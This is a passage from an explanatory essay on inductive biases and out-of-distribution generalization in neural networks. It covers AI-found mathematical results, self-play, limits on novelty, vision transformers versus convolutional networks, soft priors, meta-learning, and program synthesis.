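No training set contained these results, so neural networks can contribute knowledge that was not in their data. This differs from the extrapolation in earlier sections because sample points from a curve do not determine how it continues, whereas the axioms and definitions of mathematics already determine whether a counterexample works. A model that has read them has all the information it needs, but it must still find a route to the answer among an enormous number of possible ones.

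### Known methods in a new order

One explanation for these successes is that the models combine methods from the literature. Shortly after the unit distance result, Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, judged that the systems were still mostly "rehashing techniques" they had absorbed. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment with Vafa, gives the models slightly more credit. According to Zhang Jiaxin, he calls the unit distance result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced new small abstractions instead of relying on brute force. But the result still combined ideas that mathematicians had already published.

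This resembles the network that learned long addition from worked steps, where each step was familiar and only the whole sum was outside the training range. A proof can also be new even if each of its steps is familiar, and mathematicians too build most of their proofs from known methods. The new abstractions suggest that not every step was familiar, though it is hard to distinguish a clever combination of known methods from a new idea.

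### Search with a reliable check

Mathematical proofs can also be checked by anyone, however they were found. If a model's proposed proofs are right only once in 10,000 attempts, 100,000 attempts have about a 99.995% chance of including a correct one, and reliable checking will find it. The roughly 99,990 failures waste only the time and computation spent producing and checking them. A weather model with the same success rate would be useless, because nobody could tell which forecast was right before the storm arrived.

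The Jacobian counterexample suits this approach especially well. It can be checked by multiplying out a determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Yet Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), considered it highly unlikely that brute force would find it. Three polynomials of degree up to five in three variables have 168 coefficients, so even if each can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible maps. To succeed, a search must try promising candidates very early, so it needs a strong inductive bias toward the right kind of candidate.

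### Systems that make their own training data

Such a preference might come from data that a system generates itself. A commenter on lsusr's essay pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games. The commenter wrote that its efficiency is infinite if only outside data is counted. If a system can improve its own data set, its learning algorithm doesn't need to improve at all.

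AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Before each move, a search looks ahead, using the network to judge the positions it reaches, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the games reach positions that had not appeared in earlier games. The network still learns only from its training range, but self-play keeps extending that range.

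The commenter thought a network could learn about the curves in the essay through a similar process. An AI that could play with mathematics and plots, guided by the taste it had picked up from human text, would eventually come across sines and spirals by itself.

Self-play needs a way to check results without error. In chess the rules provide this, and in mathematics a proof checker can, by verifying every step of a formal proof. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for Olympiad problems, learned partly from its own proofs that a checker had accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 2026 results came from this kind of practice, how much from training on existing text and how much from long searches while solving the problems.

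Theories in physics have to be tested against nature. A model trained on text up to 1900 could invent experiments with light, but the invented results would follow the physics of its day, which predicted that brighter light would knock electrons out of metal with more energy. In 1902, Philipp Lenard found that brighter light knocked out more electrons but did not give them more energy. Training on the invented results would reinforce the mistake. The commenter saw this danger and argued that a system should extend its data only at the boundary, in steps short enough for its existing judgement to assess.

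### Two papers on the limits of novelty

The strongest recent claim on the other side comes from Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They argue that a language model cannot produce valid scientific data for a task that meets any of three conditions:

1. It lies outside the convex hull of the training data.

2. It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data do not encode.

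3. It requires information from after the cutoff.

In one study, a model wrote programs to simulate measurements from a short circuit with diodes, once given only basic values and once given the full laboratory procedure. The simulated voltage, current and resistance agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a typical mismatch of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with 0.006 ohms in the real experiment. When the model had the full procedure, all the simulated voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, where the circuit's behaviour is simple, so they missed the curved part that the experiment was about.

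The missed curve is a real failure of prediction, but the perfect fit is not. The smaller number is only rounding error from calculating one quantity from the other two. The program left out the noise that independent instruments would add, so its output is a poor imitation of experimental data. However, a physicist without measurements could not supply the noise of a particular sensor either.

The mathematical results are a problem for the general claim. If a theorem that nobody had proved before the cutoff counts as beyond the horizon, then models have crossed it. If it does not count, because the axioms already imply it, then the horizon does not limit mathematics or any other science that works by deriving consequences from known laws. lsusr's transistor would largely fall in that category. Lying outside the convex hull is also a poor predictor of failure, since image classifiers do well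 on pictures that are nearly all outside it. The claim holds up best for facts that someone has to measure.

Uzunoglu and colleagues derive a more modest limit. They start from monofacts, which are facts that occur exactly once in the training data. An old statistical rule uses the share of monofacts to estimate how much remains unseen. If 200 of 1,000 birds in a survey are each the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this rule to show that a well-calibrated language model (one whose probabilities match how often things are true) must make false statements at about the monofact rate. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves practically no room for discovery.

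Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier of plausible conjectures, each true with a probability between α and β. For a calibrated model with plenty of data, the chance that a statement it generates is a discovery is then at most about

β × (the monofact rate).

With a monofact rate of 20% and β of 10%, that is one statement in 50. If one frontier conjecture in ten is true, a model that states such conjectures makes, on average, nine errors for every discovery.

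They tested the link by training two open models on data with different shares of monofacts. In one task, the models received a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal, and had to name the exact material. The training materials came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. The more monofacts in the training set, the more new materials the models identified, and the same held for edits to DNA sequences. On unseen materials from the older database, errors rose along with discoveries. Training on the same data three or five times removed the trend because it made the models' confidence less reliable. Rare facts about DNA helped with materials only when the training also included materials.

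This is a small version of Hassabis's test, and the models passed some of it, though naming a compound whose elements and structure are already given is much narrower than finding a new law. It also fits the mathematical results. The ratio of errors to discoveries applies to what a model generates before anyone checks it, and nine errors per discovery is a good ratio when a proof checker can catch the errors.

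### New axioms

The remaining objection is that some discoveries do not follow from what people already accept. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, distinguishes abduction, which proposes a new explanation, from deduction, which derives results from rules, and induction, which infers rules from many cases. Zahavy argues that induction cannot account for general relativity because Einstein had very little data that contradicted Newton, and that deduction cannot either because nobody can deduce a theory's axioms. The paper grants that a language model might derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if given them, but calls it "structurally incapable" of making the leap to them.

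The 2026 results concern proofs and counterexamples within accepted mathematics, so they do not refute this. However, one historical case does not establish that the limit is structural. Zahavy suggests that models grounded in simulated physical worlds could supply what is missing, but current video generators are not good enough for that, since they make balls bounce higher than their starting point.

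*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a related argument from Max Planck's work on the light that hot objects give off. Theorists can absorb a small discrepancy by adjusting an assumption. But the physics of Planck's day implied that hot objects would radiate without limit at high frequencies, and only a new axiom, that energy comes in packets, removed the contradiction.

Einstein had no contradiction of that size to start from when he developed general relativity. The best-known anomaly was that Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that the orbit fits if gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Hall's law would have passed a test on Mercury alone, but the Moon's motion later ruled it out. Einstein's theory gives the 43 arcseconds without any adjustable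 number. In Zhang Jiaxin's account, Mullainathan proposes that developers judge AI scientists by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by how accurately they predict. Those criteria would have distinguished Einstein's theory from Hall's in 1915.

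## Where the right assumptions should come from

A preference for simple theories that explain a lot is an inductive bias. Researchers who agree that networks need good biases still disagree about which ones to aim for and who or what should supply them.

Researchers advocate different ways to get a system to assume that moving a cat sideways in a picture doesn't change what it is. An engineer can design a neural network so that it must treat the original and shifted pictures alike, or leave out that constraint and train the network on millions of pictures with cats in every position. A penalty during training can discourage the network from treating shifted pictures differently without making it impossible. The engineer can also train the network on many small tasks in which position never matters, so that it learns to ignore position in the next task. Or a computer can search for a short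 program that finds the cat wherever it is.

### Building the structure in

Marcus would fix the network that could not copy odd numbers by giving it variables, and operations that apply to whatever value a variable holds, as in algebra. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018), Peter Battaglia and colleagues made the related argument that networks should represent a scene as objects and relations and apply the same small function to every related pair, as the shortest-path networks do.

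Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio proposed a longer list of assumptions for deliberate, step-by-step thinking in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). They assume that a few high-level variables, such as objects and agents, cause changes in one another, that each piece of knowledge involves only a few variables, and that chains of reasoning are short. They also assume that when the data change, usually only one or two of the underlying mechanisms have changed. If camels move to meadows, for example, the background changes but the camels don't, so a network that handles the two in separate modules would need to adjust only the background module.

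Taylor Webb, Ishan Sinha and Jonathan Cohen built something like a variable into a neural network. The network stores an encoding of each picture in one column of a memory, and a controller writes a tag beside it in another. When a new picture arrives, the memory returns the tags of stored pictures that resemble it. The controller works only with tags, so it can apply a rule such as "the third is the same as the first" to pictures it wasn't trained on. Rocha and colleagues point out that the network loses this ability without the separation between encodings and tags.

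Symmetry can be built into the architecture in a similar way. In one of their experiments, the correct output was 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and some of the networks received only r. The points (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have r = 5, so these networks had to give them the same output. These networks' error was 0.049 on ordinary test points and 0.046 in directions missing from training. At distances missing from training it was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks. The symmetry guaranteed the same output in every direction, but the networks still had to fit how the output depends on distance.

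Designers can build into a network only what they already know. Rocha and colleagues say that building in rotations does not also give a network the inverse-square law, and that every new field needs a new specification. A wrong or incomplete specification can do harm, as the partly correct feature maps did in the wave experiments. To the objection that building in assumptions is cheating, they reply that every network has a prior anyway. A declared assumption can at least be read and disputed, and a general one is worth the effort of specifying because it applies to many tasks.

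### Learning it from more data

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the opposite case in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision got early gains by encoding human knowledge, but that general methods that could use more computing power later overtook this approach. Ebtekar and colleagues add that in vision, the convolutional networks that displaced hand-designed image features have since largely given way to networks with less built-in structure.

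Vision transformers replaced them. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and gave the sequence of patches to a standard transformer. At the start of training, the position codes carried no information about which patches were neighbours. The team pretrained networks on random subsets of a collection of 303 million labelled pictures. With 9 million pictures, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computation, but with 90 million or more it did better. After training, nearby patches had similar position codes, and the codes reflected rows and columns, so the network had learned the layout of pictures from the training data.

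Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) goes further by treating every pixel as a token, which removes the remaining built-in preference for relating neighbouring pixels. Its models did better than comparable models that had the preference in all three kinds of task it covers.

But convolutional networks improve with data too. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pretrained a purely convolutional design, NFNet, on about 4 billion pictures. These are the accuracies on ImageNet after a final round of training on ImageNet itself:

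| Network | Type | Pretraining pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-L | convolutional | 303 million | 87.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | transformer | 303 million | 88.6% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | about 3 billion | 90.2% |
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | about 4 billion | 90.4% |

Smith and colleagues estimate that the last two took about the same amount of computing, 120,000 and 110,000 hours on one processor core. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already reported that well-designed convolutional networks did no worse than similarly sized transformers after pretraining on a large collection of pictures. Smith and colleagues see their result as support for Sutton, because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. It is weaker support for the idea that fewer built-in assumptions are better, because the convolutional bias helped when there were few pictures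 and did no visible harm when there were billions.

Pretraining can also supply a bias for later tasks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested the same transformer on 19 varied tasks with only 1,000 training examples each. It averaged 72.7% after pretraining on 14 million images and 76.3% after pretraining on 303 million. The architecture and the 1,000 examples were the same, so the gain came from what the network had learned beforehand. This is good evidence that a learned prior reduces the amount of data needed for a later task.

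None of this tests extrapolation, because the new pictures are mostly of the same kinds as the old ones. In the experiments on moving balls, which did test it, a hundred times more video brought no steady gain outside the training range. Some neuroscientists answer that extrapolation is rarely necessary. On their account, called direct fit, brains and networks both sample the world so densely that almost every new situation falls between old ones. They trained a recurrent network to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, leaving out exactly 3 and 4. It continued waves at 3 and 4 well and failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6. The direct fit approach is to sample widely enough that few cases fall outside the training range, and to accept failure on those that do. That is reasonable for recognising faces, where one can collect examples of nearly everything that will come up,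 but much less so for predicting a storm stronger than any on record.

### Preferring without forbidding

A third group wants networks that can represent anything and merely lean towards some answers. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a leaning a soft inductive bias, and contrasts it with restrictions that rule answers out. Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms, fitted by minimizing

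misfit to the examples + the sum over j of γʲ·wⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so that higher powers cost more. The model uses low powers where they are enough and higher ones where the data demand them. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15, whatever the number of examples.

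Wilson writes that such a model will choose a straight line when the data lie on one. With this formula that is only approximately true, and the approximation matters outside the training range. Take the three examples from the first section, on the line y = x at 1, 2 and 3, and let the model use powers up to x³. With γ = 2, the cheapest curve through the examples is not the line but

x − 0.051·(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

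because bending slightly allows a smaller coefficient on x. Between 1 and 3 this curve stays within 0.02 of the line, and at x = 10 it gives −15.8. With γ = 100 it gives 9.6. The strength of the preference therefore decides the continuation, and the examples say almost nothing about how strong it should be.

The evidence for soft biases is better when the task stays close to the data. Wilson describes residual pathway priors, in which a network has both a symmetric part and an unrestricted part, and a penalty favours the symmetric one. On molecules, whose properties don't change when they rotate, this worked as well as building the symmetry in. Where the symmetry was only approximate or absent, it worked much better than building it in. Vision transformers can even treat shifted pictures more consistently than convolutional networks. A convolutional network usually shrinks the picture by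 keeping only some of the values, and a shift of one pixel changes which values it keeps.

Wilson also offers a theorem. Suppose a trained model fits in a description of K bits, in a coding scheme fixed before anyone looks at the data, and there are n independent examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 50,000 training examples, a model that can be described in 1,000 bits has, at 95% confidence, a true error at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error. With 10,000 bits, the margin is 26 points. Real networks have millions of weights, but some compress well enough that a refined version of the bound guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones, so extra weights can strengthen the preference for simple rules.

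Here "true error" means the error on new examples from the same source, so the theorem doesn't cover extrapolation. Philosophers have also questioned what it explains within the training distribution. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish two kinds of simplicity. Classical theorems in learning theory concern a whole class of models, and guarantee that training error is a good guide to true error if the class is not too flexible. Newer explanations concern a single model, which counts as simple because its weights are small, its graph is smooth or its description is short. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects those properties to good predictions without a further assumption about the problem. They argue that the bound above also depends on such an assumption, because it is tight only if short descriptions in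 the chosen code happen to fit the data.

The two kinds of simplicity do not always go together. The curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, yet for any number of suitably placed points and any division of them into two groups, some α separates the groups. Whether a single rule is simple also depends on how one writes it down. For example, one choice of logarithmic scales in the first section made x² a straight line, and another did the same for an exponential.

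Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the preference for simple rules. The first is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim. The second is to point out that people collect and organize data in ways that tend to leave simple patterns in it. The third is to claim only that simple rules work for particular kinds of problems, and to argue each case.

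Ebtekar and colleagues accept that "simple" can name almost any preference, and replace it with "accessible", meaning easy to specify with the information one already has. Their counting argument also applies to evolution. If every possible function were equally common among the first creatures, those that survived three days of selection would do no better than chance on the fourth. But if simple molecular machines are more common because they form more easily, the survivors can do better than chance on functions that such machines compute.

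From this idea they derive an ideal predictor that weights every program by how short it is, given all the information available. Another method can beat it by a wide margin only if that method already contains information about the data. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but no computer can run the ideal predictor, and specialized methods can beat it by a large margin. The result describes what an ideal learner should prefer but doesn't establish how closely any actual network matches it.

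### Practising on many small tasks

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks lack the ability to combine known parts systematically. Someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and they argued that nothing in a network ensures this. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, set out to train the ability directly.

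Meta-learning for compositionality trains a standard transformer on a long series of episodes. Each episode has its own small invented language and a few worked examples. "Dax" might stand for a red circle, "wif" for a green one, and "dax fep" for three red circles. The network has to work out what "wif fep" means. In the next episode the words mean something else. Memorizing meanings therefore doesn't help, and the network can lower its error only by inferring them from the examples and combining them.

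Lake and Baroni gave a problem of this kind to 25 people, who studied 14 examples and then answered new questions. People's answers followed the rules of the language 80.7% of the time, and the network's 82.4%. The rates are close partly because the training answers deliberately included some typical human mistakes. On SCAN, the commands from the section on longer sums, the network's error rates were below 1% when it had to use a new word in known patterns. When the test required longer action sequences than any in training, it got every command wrong.

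Practice on many tasks thus taught the network to handle new combinations but not greater lengths. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* reports a similar success on another task. After practising on a range of tasks, a network handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped in blocks than when they were mixed. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes such practice as giving a network a prior over tasks.

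Someone still has to choose the tasks. Lake and Baroni's episodes all came from grammars in which the meaning of a phrase depends on its parts in a regular way, so the designers built the assumption into the training tasks instead of the architecture. Writing such tasks is often easier than working out which architecture would have the same effect. To get longer outputs as well, an engineer could try episodes in which the questions need longer answers than the examples do. Each episode would then train the network to extrapolate slightly, but only up to the length of the longest answers in its training.

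### Searching for an exact rule

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, thinks that fitting a smooth function is the wrong approach to some problems, however good its biases are. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet separates two kinds of abstraction. One is based on how similar things are, which suits recognizing beetles or faces. The other is based on exact matches of structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job. A few lines of code can sort a list of any length, but a network trained to sort lists of five numbers needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining for lists of ten.

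Program synthesis searches for such code automatically. The computer tries combinations of basic operations until it finds a program that turns every example input into the right output. Two or three examples can be enough, because most short programs fail on the first one.

Chollet's main evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles published in 2019 in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule behind them. Between 2019 and 2025, language models grew about 50,000-fold, and the scores of those that answered directly rose from 0% to around 10%. OpenAI's o3, which tried many lines of reasoning on each puzzle, scored 76% in December 2024 at about $200 a puzzle and 88% at over $20,000. The jump came from searching while solving, not from size alone. But o3 is a neural network that searches through text, so the result is clearer evidence for search than for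 programs.

The time a program search takes depends on how many candidates the computer has to try. With 20 basic operations, there are 20¹², or about 4 quadrillion, programs of twelve steps. If the problem splits into three stages of four steps, and the computer can check each stage separately, it has to try at most 480,000 candidates. A person or a machine must first find that split, and Chollet wants a network to do it by learning from earlier successes which programs to try first.

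Rocha and colleagues turn this preference for exact rules into a general criterion, which they call exactness at inference. Under this criterion, a system generalizes outside its training distribution only if the operation it carries out has the same structure as the process that produced the data, so that the two agree on every input, not only the training inputs. The system may use gradient descent to find the rule, as long as it executes the rule when making predictions. One system they discuss, differentiable inductive logic programming, uses gradient descent to learn from whole numbers between 0 and 6, then extracts a logical program, discards the network, and works on numbers of any size.

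The criterion can also be used to check a design before running it. A prediction is subject to the limits of all the fitted components on its path, and only those. In the 1/r² experiment, the fitted part received distance but not direction. Fitted components in a chain can also pass on their errors. If each of 20 stages doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001, the total can reach 105, while exact stages add no error.

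Given a list of operations and points on part of a ring, their own search recovered the formula behind the rippling pattern mentioned earlier, sin(x² + y²), to the limit of computer arithmetic. Without sine on the list, it returned a wrong formula, but the failure was visible in the training data, where the mean squared error was 0.022. When a network fits its training data well but extrapolates badly, the failure is seldom visible there.

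Rocha and colleagues' boldest claim is that people have supplied the exact part in every known repair, whether it is a symmetry, a memory with tags or a conservation law, so scaling up a network enlarges only the fitted part. Much of the work in earlier sections fits this claim. For example, people chose the circle for the wave and the minimum for shortest paths.

One difficulty with this position is that part of the criterion is true by definition, since a system that agrees with the real process on every input will extrapolate correctly. Another is that many users don't need exactness. Polynomials that only approximated the free energy still located phase transitions outside the training range, with errors of several percent. Such approximations do get worse with distance, as Rocha and colleagues could reply, but a forecaster may need to go only a little past the edge of the range.

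The third difficulty is with the claim about people. A language model that writes a program for a new puzzle produces an exact rule that nobody wrote for that puzzle. Rocha and colleagues count loops that repeatedly improve a Python program as a form of rule induction, so by their own account machines already supply some of the rules. People did invent Python and write most of the code the models learned from, so any success could be traced back to them. But the same argument would apply to a human programmer, who also learned from other people.

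Programs aren't better for every task either. Rocha and colleagues cite an experiment on ARC-AGI in which Wen-Ding Li's team trained two models with the same architecture on the same puzzles, one to write programs and the other to predict the answer grid directly. The program-writing model was better at precise computation and at combining several ideas, while the other was better at fuzzier, perceptual puzzles.

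### Where the positions conflict

Some of the dispute is only about how assumptions get into a system. Sutton and Chollet disagree less than they appear to, because search is one of the two general methods Sutton recommends, and a program search with a small, general list of operations encodes little human knowledge about any one task. Lake and Baroni's exercises and Battaglia's shared functions can express the same belief about how parts combine, so an engineer can choose whichever is easier to write down and check.

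A hard bias (a strict rule) and a soft one (a strong penalty) are difficult to tell apart inside the training range, where the soft one is safer because evidence can overrule it. Far outside that range, any small violation the penalty allows can grow, as the cubic's error did from 0.02 to almost 26, and there is no evidence to correct it. Someone confident of a symmetry therefore has a reason to build it in for distant predictions, even if a soft version scores the same on every held-out example.

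Direct fit and exactness at inference conflict more deeply, because they imply different ways to spend the next million dollars. Direct fit favors buying examples closer to the cases that matter, while exactness at inference favors building a system that finds rules. Rocha and colleagues describe results that would prove them wrong. One would be a fitted network that keeps agreeing exactly with a process not made of straight pieces, on shifts an opponent has chosen. Another would be extrapolation beyond what a network can represent exactly that keeps improving with more data or larger models. The tests on moving balls showed no such improvement, but those models were far smaller than today's leading systems.

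The evidence so far favors Marcus on some tasks and Sutton on others. Vision transformers could leave out a built-in assumption about the two-dimensional layout of pictures because every training picture contains evidence of it. A set of 20-digit sums contains no evidence about how to match digits 101 places apart, so a network that matches those digits correctly got that assumption from somewhere else. Sutton's lesson comes from fields where more data and computation could eventually make up for a missing assumption, while Marcus's examples involve missing assumptions about inputs that the data leave out.
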